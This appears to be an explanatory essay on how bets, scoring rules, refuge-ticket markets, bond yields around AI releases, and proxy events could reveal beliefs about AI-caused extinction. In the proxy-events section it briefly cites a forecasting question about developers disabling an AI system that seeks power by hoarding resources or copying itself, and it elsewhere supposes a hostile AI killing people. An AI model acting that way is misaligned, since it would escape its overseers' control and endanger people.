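In 2024 Vasco Grilo, who thought extinction extremely unlikely, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. In return Greg Colbourn, who supports the group, promised to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs were still alive. Colbourn then made a bet with Caplan, who reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan thought this was a much better deal than his first, because he would double his money in under four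 years instead of 13. He added that people who fear AI should also prefer it, since AI has advanced faster than most people expected in 2017.

### What accepting a bet implies

Suppose someone receives 1 now and must repay R at the horizon T if the world still exists. If she could earn interest at a rate r after inflation, the 1 would grow to (1 + r)ᵀ by then. She expects to repay (1 − q)R, so she should accept if

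(1 − q)R ≤ (1 + r)ᵀ

In the 2017 bet, R was 2 and T was 13 years. At an interest rate of 2%, the right-hand side is 1.29, so she should accept only if q is at least about 35%, and someone in Caplan's position should accept only if his q is below that. The table shows how the break-even probability changes with the interest rate.

| Interest rate after inflation | Break-even for double the money in 13 years | Break-even for double the money in 4 years |
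|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

A person who could earn 5.5% should take Yudkowsky's side of the 2017 bet even if she thinks extinction is impossible. Interest matters less in the four-year bet, so Colbourn's acceptance is better evidence that he thinks the risk is high. But a single bet shows only whether someone's estimate is above or below a threshold, and few people put the risk near 40%. Finding out whether someone believes the risk is 1% or 10% requires an offer whose terms depend on the probability they report.

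### A payment rule for any belief

Let the reporter choose p. She receives p − p²/2 now, and owes p at the horizon if the world still exists. Leaving interest aside, her expected gain is

p − p²/2 − (1 − q)p = qp − p²/2

Her expected gain is largest when p equals q. Suppose the unit is $10,000 and she believes that extinction has a 10% chance. If she reports 10%, she receives $950 now and owes $1,000. She thinks she has a 90% chance of repaying, so her expected gain is $50. If she reports 5%, she receives $487.50 and owes $500, and her expected gain is $37.50. If she reports 20%, she receives $1,800 and owes $2,000, and her expected gain is zero.

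The rule works like a lender who offers worse terms as the loan grows. At a report of p, one more dollar of debt brings 1 − p dollars now. Someone who puts the risk at 10% expects each extra dollar of debt to cost her 90 cents, so she stops at a report of 10%, where it brings her 90 cents.

Let x be 1 if the world ends and 0 if it survives. Her final gain is then xp − p²/2, which *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) identifies as a form of the strictly proper quadratic scoring rule. This gain equals x/2 minus half the Brier penalty, and her report cannot change x/2. The only new feature is that she gets the winnings first and gives them back if the world survives.

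It therefore has the same problem as the Brier score with risk-averse people, except that the safe report is zero instead of 50%. A report of zero brings no money and no debt, so risk-averse people report a lower probability than they believe. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a known correction that adjusts each payment for the reporter's attitude to risk, but the questioner has to know that attitude.

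### Impatience looks like risk

Most people would rather owe a dollar in 13 years than pay one today. Let d be the value today of a dollar at the horizon, given that the world survives. The reporter's expected gain becomes p − p²/2 − d(1 − q)p, and her best report is

p = 1 − d(1 − q)

With d = 0.9, someone who sees no risk reports a 10% risk, because the rule offers her an interest-free loan and she has to claim some risk to get it.

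| Belief | d = 1 | d = 0.9 | 2% a year for 13 years (d = 0.77) | 2% a year for 74 years (d = 0.23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 23% | 77% |
| 1% | 1% | 11% | 23% | 77% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 30% | 79% |

The questioner can charge interest to cancel the effect, but the interest rate has to match the reporter's own discount rate, d. If the questioner charges 2% a year for 13 years and the reporter's own rate is 2.5%, she will report a risk of about 6% even if she sees none. If her own rate is 1.5%, she will report zero even if she believes there is a 5% chance of extinction. Nobody knows their own discount rate to within half a percentage point, and the resulting errors are larger than the risks regulators most want to measure. Attempts to infer extinction risk from bond yields have the same problem.

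She also gains little from honesty when the risk is small. Her expected gain from an honest report is q²/2 of the unit, or 0.00005 at a belief of 1%. To make honesty worth $1,000 to her, the questioner would have to set the unit at $20 million, advance her $199,000 and take back $200,000 if the world survived. At 2% a year, she could earn about $58,000 in interest on the advance over 13 years, so the $1,000 would matter little to her.

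Someone who expects AI either to kill everyone or to make people rich has a further reason to overstate the risk of extinction. If she expects to be three times as wealthy at the horizon, a dollar may be worth only a third as much to her then, which lowers d to 0.33. In that case her best report is 67% even if she sees no risk at all.

### Why pessimists don't borrow

The questioner also has to compete with banks, because a bank loan is already a bet on the end of the world. The bank cannot collect after extinction. Suppose a reporter can borrow and save as much as she likes at 2% a year after inflation. A bank will then give her 77 cents now for each dollar she promises to repay in 13 years. She borrows from the questioner until another dollar of debt brings only 77 cents, which means she reports 23%, and she borrows anything more from the bank. She does this whether she thinks extinction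 is impossible or likely, so her report reflects only the bank's interest rate.

Yudkowsky once proposed a market in such contracts. According to a comment under Fox's *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Robin Hanson, an economist known for his work on prediction markets, objected that the different factors that set a long-term interest rate are hard to separate. Yudkowsky gave up the idea.

When someone cannot borrow freely, their beliefs can affect the probability they report. Colbourn said banks would not lend to him because he had no steady income, so his bets are more informative about his beliefs than they would be if he had a salary and a mortgage offer.

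Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This doesn't follow for moderate pessimists. Suppose a woman spends $50,000 a year, can borrow without interest, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the world will end halfway through the rest of her life. If each doubling of her spending adds equally to her satisfaction, her best plan is to spend about $52,600 a year before that date and $47,400 a year after it. The change is worth as much to her as a pay rise of about $70 a year, which wouldn't persuade most people to rearrange their finances. If she thought the chance was 50%, the best plan would be worth about $2,900 a year, so Caplan has a better case against people who think extinction is more likely than not.

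Even they have other reasons to hold back. *You can't really bet on doom* gives the example of someone who bets on a collapse between 2028 and 2030. He loses because those years bring record growth and the collapse that ends the world comes in 2032. The essay puts most weight on social pressure, since someone who empties her pension fund looks unserious to the officials and funders she is trying to persuade. According to the essay, people who learn they have a fatal illness also change their non-medical spending surprisingly little, so ordinary spending is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe her own forecast.

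Colbourn wanted to show he meant what he said, and thought money for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. Both motives could make the bet attractive to someone whose q was well below the break-even.

### Getting the money back

An optimist who pays in advance also risks that the pessimist won't repay. Garett Jones (Econlib, 2012) calls such a contract an "uninsurance policy", because the seller collects the premium first and pays out only if nothing goes wrong. He thinks the obstacle is the seller's trustworthiness. He suggests that a promise of $2 in 12 years should be plenty for $1 today if the seller can put up collateral, and perhaps $4 if she can't. A lender who wants twice as much without collateral is treating the chance of repayment as about one in two.

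The reporter knows better than anyone how likely she is to repay. Suppose she puts the probability of extinction at q and would repay with probability s if it doesn't happen. Ignoring interest, her best report is 1 − s(1 − q). If she sees no risk of extinction but a 20% chance of dying first, and doesn't care what her heirs owe, she reports 20%. A reader who replied to Fox similarly noted that an individual's bet on extinction before 2040 is a bet on extinction or her own death. A comment on Caplan's 2017 post adds that a debtor's ability to pay may depend on how strongly he believes the forecast, since someone sure the world will end has no reason to keep savings for afterward.

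Collateral helps if the pessimist can keep using it. She can pledge her house, keep living in it and spend the advance. If she has to lock cash in an account instead, she is worse off. To have $200 in 13 years at 2% interest, she would need to set aside about $155 now, but the advance is only $100, so she would have about $55 less to spend before the date she expects everyone to die.

Executives and officials can keep the advance by leaving their posts before repayment is due. A minister who collects now and leaves the debt to her successor has an s of zero, so she does best by reporting 100%. If the debt followed her personally, the questioner would still have to find her and make her pay. A regulator who used the rule on AI companies would also lend the most money to the companies that reported the greatest danger.

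### Tickets to a refuge

In *Refuge Markets*, Hanson suggests a market that needs no loan. People would trade tickets to a shelter, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and power and a resident population of experts. Each ticket would give an amateur a place there for a set period. Hanson chose tickets because people can trade them now and they would stay valuable as close to the end as possible. Traders who expect a catastrophe would bid up the price, and they could profit by reselling their tickets while money is still useful.

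The price of a bed in a mine also depends on interest rates, people's wealth and the local economy. In *Compare Refuge, Resort* Hanson therefore pairs each refuge with a plain hotel that offers similar comforts but little protection. He uses the number of hotel tickets that a trader must give up for one refuge ticket as the indicator of disaster. One such pair is a cheap airport hotel and a refuge dug underneath it. He cites a $2 million shelter that can keep 36 people alive for four years, or less than $14,000 per person per year.

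Suppose a week in either the refuge or the hotel is worth $300 in quiet times. Suppose traders also think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that week, that a refuge ticket would raise the holder's chance of surviving one by 30 percentage points, and that survival is worth $10 million to the holder. The protection is then worth $300, so a refuge ticket costs $600, twice as much as a hotel ticket. The price would be the same if the risk were three times as high and the refuge a third as useful. Hanson thinks the tickets would be most valuable for making comparisons. For example, traders could buy some tickets valid only if a government adopts a policy, such as a geoengineering programme, and others valid only if it doesn't. If the ratio of refuge to hotel prices is higher with the policy, traders expect the policy to make a disaster more likely.

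Hanson addresses some of the practical difficulties. Because some ticket holders might not arrive in time, he would sell several tickets for each place, at different levels of priority. Administrators might refuse to honour tickets in an emergency, but he argues that this would distort the comparison between policies only if refusal were more likely under one than the other. A commenter on the first proposal thought the authorities would confiscate the tickets. Fox adds that tickets matter only in disasters where shelters help.

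Because of that last limit, the price ratio can't measure the risk of extinction. If a hostile AI could kill the people in the mine too, a refuge ticket would offer no more protection than a hotel ticket, and both would sell for the same price however likely the attack was. The ratio can carry information about pandemics and nuclear wars, which the residents might survive, and about the earlier stages of a worse catastrophe.

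*Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* accepts that refuge tickets may get round the problem of collecting, but argues that people are so irrational about existential risks that a market can do little to discipline them. At the ticket prices above, for example, someone who sells a $300 bed as a $600 refuge ticket makes $300 if no catastrophe happens that week. The profit is the same whether the risk was 1 in 10,000, which would make the price fair, or 1 in a million, which would make it almost double the fair price. Traders who are right about the risk will therefore take centuries to earn more than those who are wrong.

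## Real interest rates and asset prices as implicit forecasts

The market for government bonds is far larger than any market in refuge tickets could be. Some economists think bond prices already reflect people's beliefs about extinction, even though no bond pays anyone for predicting it. A lender gives up money now to get more later, so someone who doubts that humanity will survive until then has less reason to lend. If enough people had such doubts, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract lenders.

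The relevant interest rate is the real rate, meaning the rate after inflation. Several governments sell inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. The yield on such a bond, which is the annual return to someone who buys it today and holds it until repayment, is therefore a fairly direct measure of the real rate.

### The Ramsey rule with a hazard

Suppose a saver gives up a dollar today and receives 1 + r dollars next year. Three things make next year's money less valuable to her. She is impatient, so she discounts the future at a rate ρ. She expects her consumption to grow at a rate g, and an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. The symbol γ stands for her aversion to uneven consumption: when her consumption rises by 1%, the value to her of one more dollar falls by about γ%. Finally, there is a hazard h that she will not be alive to spend the money. Saving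 and spending are equally attractive to her when

(1 + r)(1 − h) = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)ᵞ

For small rates, this is close to

r = ρ + γg + h

Economists call the formula without h the Ramsey rule. If the interest rate were lower than this, people would try to save less and borrow more, and the shortage of savings would push the rate up.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, applied this reasoning to AI. With impatience of 1%, a γ of 1 and growth of 1%, the real rate is 2%. If people expected AI to raise growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. If they expected AI to kill everyone soon, a higher h would also raise the rate. A very high real rate therefore wouldn't show whether investors expected rapid growth or extinction, but a low one is some evidence that they expect neither.

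The prices of other assets would not show whether investors expected extinction or great wealth. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) compares extinction, or "doom", with "bliss", a future so rich that nobody lacks anything. An extra dollar is useless in both, so in their model giving doom a certain probability affects every price exactly as giving bliss the same probability would.

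The effect of expected growth on real interest rates is also less certain than the effect of expected extinction. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings new things to buy, for example, people may value an extra dollar as much as before, even as they get richer. The same is true if they care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours'. Chow and colleagues point out that in both cases a boom would leave real rates unchanged, while expected extinction would still raise them.

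### How small a hazard yields can show

A hazard of 0.1% a year adds only 0.1 percentage point to the real rate. The table shows how much several beliefs about extinction would raise the yield on a bond lasting as long as the forecast, if all investors held them. The last column gives the rise in expected growth that would have the same effect when γ is 2.

| Chance of extinction | Added to the real yield | Equivalent rise in expected growth |
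|---|---|---|
| 1% by 2100 | 0.01 points | 0.007 points |
| 10% by 2100 | 0.14 points | 0.07 points |
| 10% within ten years | 1.05 points | 0.5 points |
| 50% within ten years | 6.9 points | 3.5 points |

Nobody can measure the growth term precisely enough to detect the smaller of these effects. According to Chow and colleagues, economists usually choose values equivalent to a γ between 0.5 and 5. If people expect growth of 1% a year, γg could then range from 0.5 to 5 percentage points. The width of that range is 45 times the effect of a 0.1% hazard.

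Uncertainty about growth further complicates the estimate, because people save more when they are unsure of their future income. In the standard version of the formula, this lowers the real rate by γ²/2 times the variance of growth. With a γ of 2, a rise in the standard deviation of growth from 2% to 3% would lower the rate by 0.1 percentage points, which would cancel the effect of a 0.1% hazard.

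Bond yields could show that investors thought extinction likely within a decade or two, but not that they had raised their estimate of the annual risk from one in a million to one in a thousand.

### Evidence on growth and saving

Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates, measured by the yields on American, British, Canadian and Australian inflation-linked bonds, with growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. They also used surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries, and subtracted the cost of insuring against a government default from each country's interest rate. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, the real rate rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, with an average of about 0.5.

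These results support the direction of the effect but provide little information about its size in any one case. Changes in expected growth explained no more than 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. The team also excluded cases in which a country's real rate moved by more than three points between surveys, but they report that including them does not change the signs. In their 2023 draft, they planned to use patent announcements to test whether growth expectations cause real rates to rise, but that part was unfinished. Andrews and Farboodi report that the June 2026 version still finds that real rates rise with growth, but now for medium-term rates. They add that earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates, found a weak or negative link.

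None of this tests the hazard term, since no country's investors have ever faced a known and rising risk of extinction. Chow and colleagues rely instead on studies of people who learn something about their own life expectancy:

- When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education.
- Another experiment in Malawi corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and they invested more in farming and livestock.
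- Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.
- In American survey data, people who expected to die sooner saved less, even after the researchers allowed for their attitudes to risk and their cognitive ability.

These studies are good evidence that people plan less for a future they don't expect to see, though they don't fit well with the claim that patients with fatal illnesses barely change their other spending. They also involve large changes in life expectancy, whereas a hazard of 0.1% a year takes less than ten months from someone with 40 years left. As Chow and colleagues acknowledge, a fall in one person's saving need not raise interest rates for a whole economy.

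### What low yields implied

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made their argument in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low at the time, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. They defined transformative AI as AI that changes human life at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

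At the end of 2022, the ten-year real yield was 1.6% in the United States and −0.2% in Britain. Their simplest regression turns these yields into growth forecasts of 2.6% and 0.7% a year for the next decade. They warn against taking these figures seriously, but both are far below 30%.

The same yields give a rough ceiling on the hazard. If investors were perfectly patient and expected no growth, the American yield would imply a hazard of 1.6% a year, or about a 15% chance of extinction within ten years. Any impatience or expected growth would lower that figure. The British yield is too low to allow for any hazard, impatience or expected growth, so something that the simple rule omits, perhaps ageing populations or longer retirements, must have been holding it down. The same factor could have offset the effect of some hazard on the American yield, so the ceiling could be too low.

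Chow and colleagues reply that transformative AI would be a big enough shock to outweigh these other influences. That is reasonable for economic growth of 30% a year or a 50% chance of extinction within a decade, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants to know whether investors put the annual hazard at 0.01% or 0.1%.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by looking at how yields change when news arrives. In their 2025 paper, Andrews and Farboodi studied the days around major model releases by five AI laboratories in 2023 and 2024. Under the Ramsey rule, long-term yields should have risen if each release made a boom or doom seem closer, but they fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi concluded that the releases led investors to expect less growth, a lower chance of doom or bliss, or both, and suggested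 that the releases may have fed pessimism about AI's effect on growth. In September, the Marginal Revolution post *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) reproduced the abstract of a later draft and gave the answer "No".

The July 2026 version, also called *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Long-term yields again fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi compared these falls with changes around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates. If the releases had no effect, the chance of a result this extreme was about 4% over a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. Over 30 trading days either side, the chance was about 13%, which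 is too high to rule out coincidence.

Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier. They changed little around the other 13, where the forecast moved later.

If the simple model is right, an average release lowered investors' forecast of annual growth by 0.049 percentage points (with a γ of 2), or lowered the annual probability of doom or bliss by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the fall in that probability would add up to 2.93 points. Since a probability can't fall below zero, if growth forecasts hadn't changed, investors in 2022 would have had to give each year of the more distant future about a 3% chance of doom or bliss, then abandon almost all of that belief while AI improved rapidly. That is very hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves say the size of the estimates is a reason to look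 for other explanations.

They also tested whether changes in the probability of doom or bliss could fully explain the price changes. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one that pay out on the same date would both be useless after doom or bliss. A change in the probability of either should therefore change both prices by the same proportion, leaving their ratio the same. The ratio did change for long-term bonds around the releases, so the probability of doom or bliss can't have been the only thing that changed.

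The main change from 2025 is that Andrews and Farboodi no longer favour one explanation. They still conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but say that what the falls mean for growth depends on the model, and that their data can't distinguish between the explanations.

### Rival explanations

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Lustig, Kung and Paron, 2026) argues that falling yields may be a sign of optimism. Tax revenue grows with the economy, while much of government spending doesn't. Congressional Budget Office figures show that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower over the next decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth would therefore make American government debt safer. The paper estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would raise the value of that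 debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. Investors would then accept a lower yield even though they expected AI to succeed.

Andrews and Farboodi checked this against the price of insurance on American government debt. If the debt had become safer around the releases, the insurance should have become cheaper, but its price mostly followed its usual trend. Yields on company bonds also fell. Andrews and Farboodi call this limited evidence, partly because they looked only at five-year insurance and because AI news can also change how risky companies are.

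Two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca show how little the theory settles. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that people who own more when transformative AI arrives will control more of the AI labour that replaces workers. People therefore compete for wealth beforehand, and accept a return on capital below the interest rate because capital also gives them a claim on that labour. In the paper's main scenarios, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

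Maresca's later paper reaches the opposite result. In its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the real rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The rate could fall, Andrews and Farboodi explain, because AI may shift wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds lose income and expect to consume less, even though the economy grows. Blockworks, a financial news outlet, quotes Maresca's statement in the later paper that the two results "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". That range is more than a hundred times as wide as the effect of a 0.1% hazard.

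The pattern also depends on which releases a study includes. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to the closed models that made up most of the original study. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around open ones, so the average over all 47 models was close to zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought Metaculus forecasts closer and those that didn't.

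The hazard could explain these movements only if investors think that closed models make doom or bliss less likely and open models make it more likely. Some people worry more about open models because nobody can recall them once they are public. But open and closed models might also differ in who profits from them, or in how much companies borrow to use them, and Björkegren's data can't separate these explanations.

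### Share prices

Share prices are even harder to interpret than bond yields. Extinction would make every share worthless, so fear of it lowers prices, while hope of profits raises them. Chow and colleagues note that faster growth would raise future profits but also the interest rate that investors use to value them, so even a boom could lower the average share price. Shareholders might also not receive the profits from transformative AI, because a government might seize the company that built it or the company might have promised to give its profits away. The most successful developer might not sell shares to the public at all, although Anthropic's share sale has made this less of a problem. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 index nor the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for AI, moved much beyond their usual trend around the releases.

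A different clue might come from how much more investors pay for AI shares than for others. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models this premium in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). In the model, a "singularity" is an event in which AI suddenly makes the economy much richer but cuts the typical investor's income. AI shares would do well in that event, so investors buy them as insurance, which raises their price. If the singularity might also kill everyone, the insurance is worth less, because a payout would be useless in that case. The table shows some of the results as the price of a share divided by its annual dividend.

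| Annual chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |

Extinction risk does reduce the premium, but the second and third rows are almost the same. A singularity that is 1% likely and has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone produces nearly the same prices as one that is 0.8% likely and kills nobody. An investor who saw only the prices could not tell which of the two the market had priced in.

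The paper also warrants some caution because AI agents wrote everything after its preface. Chen says in the preface that a proposition about households blocking AI development is wrong as written. The prices in the table do follow from the model's equations, but the model is deliberately simple.

### Who profits from correcting the price

Traders usually correct a wrong price because they can profit from it. Suppose a trader believes the risk of extinction is 1% a year and other investors think it is zero. She can borrow a 30-year inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment at maturity, sell it and hope to buy it back at a lower price. If other investors come to share her view, the bond's yield might rise from 2% to 3%, which would cut its price by about 25%. But if they never do, the price doesn't move in her favour, and she wouldn't profit from extinction either.

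A trader who expects a boom is in a better position than one who expects extinction. When growth arrives, people will want to borrow against their higher incomes, so yields should rise even if nobody believed her beforehand. Events can therefore correct a price that is wrong about growth, but they can't correct one that is wrong about extinction in time to be useful. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth weren't showing up in interest rates.

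For a hazard as small as 0.1%, the pessimist would earn little even if other investors came to agree. The yield would rise from 2% to 2.1%, and the price of the same bond would fall by about 3%, a drop that ordinary economic news could easily cancel.

Bonds have one advantage over prediction-market shares on extinction, whose prices needn't reflect anyone's beliefs. People who expect no future can save less without finding anyone to bet against, so their beliefs can affect bond yields. Individual loans like Yudkowsky's work on the same principle, but a yield combines the decisions of millions of lenders and borrowers. However, a moderate pessimist gains very little by spending more now, so yields could respond less than the Ramsey rule implies.

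Some people who fear extinction might not save less, because they reason that money matters only if they survive and plan for that case alone. The rule already accounts for survival by multiplying the value of next year's money by 1 − h. Someone who ignores that factor gives up a certain benefit today for an uncertain one later. The studies of life expectancy suggest that people account for the factor when it is large.

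Government bonds also carry risks that have nothing to do with AI. Inflation-linked bonds remove most of the effect of inflation, and subtracting the cost of default insurance from the yield removes some of the fiscal risk. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that other distortions remain. For example, inflation-linked bonds are harder to sell than ordinary ones, so buyers want a higher yield. Chow and colleagues consider these distortions fairly small, but a distortion that is small compared with the effect of a 30% boom on yields can still be larger than the effect of the hazard a regulator is looking for.

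### What a regulator could learn

Yields are most useful for checking claims about what people in general believe. If a campaigner said that most investors expected AI to kill everyone within ten years, real yields of around 2% would be strong evidence against the claim. If long-term real yields rose by several points and neither inflation nor government debt could explain it, a regulator should ask whether investors had started to expect an economic boom or a catastrophe, and she would need other evidence to find out which.

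Yields can't show whether any one developer's report is honest. Suppose a developer privately puts the hazard from its models at 1% a year and reports 0.01%. Most investors know much less about the models than the developer does, so yields, which reflect investors' beliefs, can't reveal the lie. The developer also wouldn't lose anything in the bond market by lying. If it told the truth and investors believed it, real interest rates might rise by as much as one percentage point for everyone, including the developer. A company that had to borrow $10 billion to build data centres could then pay up to $100 million a year more in interest.

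## Proxy events: scoring something that can resolve

To test a single developer's report, which bond yields can't do, a regulator needs an event that the developer can forecast and that people will be alive to check. A proxy event is an observable event that a questioner scores in place of the catastrophe because she thinks it gives information about the catastrophe. For example, she might ask the developer for the chance that an AI system will kill 1,000 people by 2030, and reward accuracy with an ordinary scoring rule. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls good proxies "elusive". Even a good one leaves most of the forecast of extinction unscored.

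### The terms that nobody can score

Let X be the catastrophe and M the proxy event. The catastrophe can happen with M or without it, so

P(X) = P(M) × P(X given M) + P(X without M)

P(X given M) is the probability of the catastrophe if M happens. P(X without M) is the probability that the catastrophe happens and M does not. A proper scoring rule can reward a forecaster for reporting P(M) honestly, but it gives no reason to report the other two terms honestly.

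Suppose an executive believes that M has a 20% chance of happening, that M would lead to extinction 10% of the time, and that extinction cannot happen without M. She therefore believes the chance of extinction is 2%. She reports 20% for M, which is her best report under the scoring rule. But she gives P(X given M) as 0.1% instead of 10% and keeps P(X without M) at zero, which makes her reported chance of extinction 0.02%. She has cut the reported risk by a factor of 100 without lowering her score. Even if M happens, the questioner can't tell whether 10% or 0.1% was the better figure.

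Adding another proxy between M and extinction only moves the problem to the last step. Suppose M leads to a second event half the time, and the second event leads to extinction 20% of the time. The total probability of extinction is still 2%. The executive can report both proxies honestly and lower the last figure from 20% to 0.2%, which again gives 0.02%.

If extinction can't happen without M, an honestly reported P(M) of 20% means the probability of extinction is at most 20%. But a regulator who suspects that developers understate the risk needs a lower bound, and P(M) doesn't provide one.

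The timing of the payment also matters. Suppose the executive receives her score only after the period in which extinction might follow M. If M happens, she has a 10% chance of never collecting it, so her catastrophe weight λ for M is 0.9 and her best report falls from 20% to 18.4%. The questioner can avoid this by choosing a proxy that resolves well before the catastrophe could happen and paying on a fixed date.

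Breaking the forecast into parts is useful because, to reach 0.02%, the executive must say openly that M would lead to extinction only once in 1,000 times, and critics can challenge that claim.

### Smaller disasters

The most obvious proxy for a catastrophe is a smaller disaster of the same type. In *Conditional Trees*, a 2024 study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues turned experts' concerns about AI into questions that can resolve. One is whether, by 2040, there will be two events within five years in which a major company's AI system causes at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage.

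An analyst with a record of such disasters could extrapolate from it. Suppose that disasters killing at least 1,000 people happen once a decade. Going from 1,000 deaths to the world's population of about eight billion takes nearly seven tenfold steps. If disasters become three times rarer with each step, one that kills everyone will happen about once in 20,000 years. If they become ten times rarer with each step, it will happen about once in 80 million years. The analyst might be able to tell from the record which pattern holds between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths, but would have to assume that it continues up to eight billion.

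A smaller disaster may also lead governments to take precautions, which would lower P(X given M). McCaslin and colleagues allowed for this with a question that resolves "yes" only if AI systems have killed more than a million people by 2050 without any human intending it, and a panel of experts then believes that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. The second condition makes a "yes" more alarming but less likely, and makes the answer depend on the panel's opinion as well as the death count.

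### Near-misses at nuclear plants

Near-misses are much more common than disasters. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a programme that estimates how close near-misses at nuclear plants came to damaging the reactor's core. Operators must report certain events and faults, and NRC staff analyse the serious ones, often with a computer model of the plant.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two measures that its staff use. If something happens that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability of core damage given that event and any equipment failures that followed. If equipment was out of order but nothing started an accident, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A fault counts as a "precursor" if the figure is at least 1 in a million, an "important"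 precursor if it is at least 1 in 10,000, and a "significant" one if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

Events that could start an accident sometimes have to meet a higher threshold to count as precursors, and that threshold depends on the plant. In July 2024 a reactor at the South Texas Project lost outside power and shut down automatically, and its emergency generators started. The staff estimated the probability of core damage at 4 in a million and counted the event as a precursor. Four months earlier, a transformer fire had shut down the Waterford reactor. The staff estimated the probability of core damage at 6 in a million but did not count the event as a precursor, because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million.

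Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 event reports in 2024. Staff analysed 24 of them and classed nine as precursors, and a tenth precursor came from an inspection. There were 74 precursors over the ten years to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. No core damage occurred in those ten years, so a regulator that recorded only core damage would have had no events to learn from.

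But two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so the estimate of that total still depends on a few rare events.

In this programme, the regulator, rather than the operator, estimates P(X given M). After a diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in 2023, the NRC reviewed the operator's evaluation and agreed that there had been no "performance deficiency". NRC staff then did their own analysis and classed the failure as a precursor at both of the plant's reactors.

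Nobody can score the regulator's figure either. Hunter's numbers imply that the 74 precursors together had at most about a 2% chance of producing core damage. If the true probabilities had been ten times as high, the decade would still probably have passed without core damage. The NRC has other reasons to trust its models. Pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates, and accidents that damaged a reactor core, such as Three Mile Island, left people alive to study them. Calculating the risk also guards against treating a near-miss as proof of safety. AI regulators have no similar record of how incidents turn into catastrophes.

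### Questions that would change a forecaster's mind

A proxy can also be a capability or an incident that harms nobody. McCaslin and colleagues asked whether experts will judge by 2030 that pathogens capable of causing extinction will soon be feasible at fairly low cost. They also asked whether developers will try, by 2050, to disable an AI system that cost more than $5 million because it has been seeking power, for example by hoarding resources or copying itself.

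To find informative questions, the team interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three "superforecasters", people with proven records of forecasting short-term questions. Each interview lasted about an hour and produced a "conditional tree", a diagram of events that would make extinction from AI by 2100 more or less likely. The team wrote 75 questions based on these interviews and narrowed the list using quick forecasts. Eight superforecasters and 11 experts then forecast the remaining questions more carefully, but each expert saw only a few.

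For each question, they gave the probability of a "yes" and the probability of extinction after a "yes". From these, the team calculated the share of each person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would be expected to remove. This share is the percentage by which the person expects their logarithmic penalty on the extinction question to fall once they know the answer. Under the executive's honest beliefs in the example above, M would remove 34% of her uncertainty. The averages for real questions were much lower.

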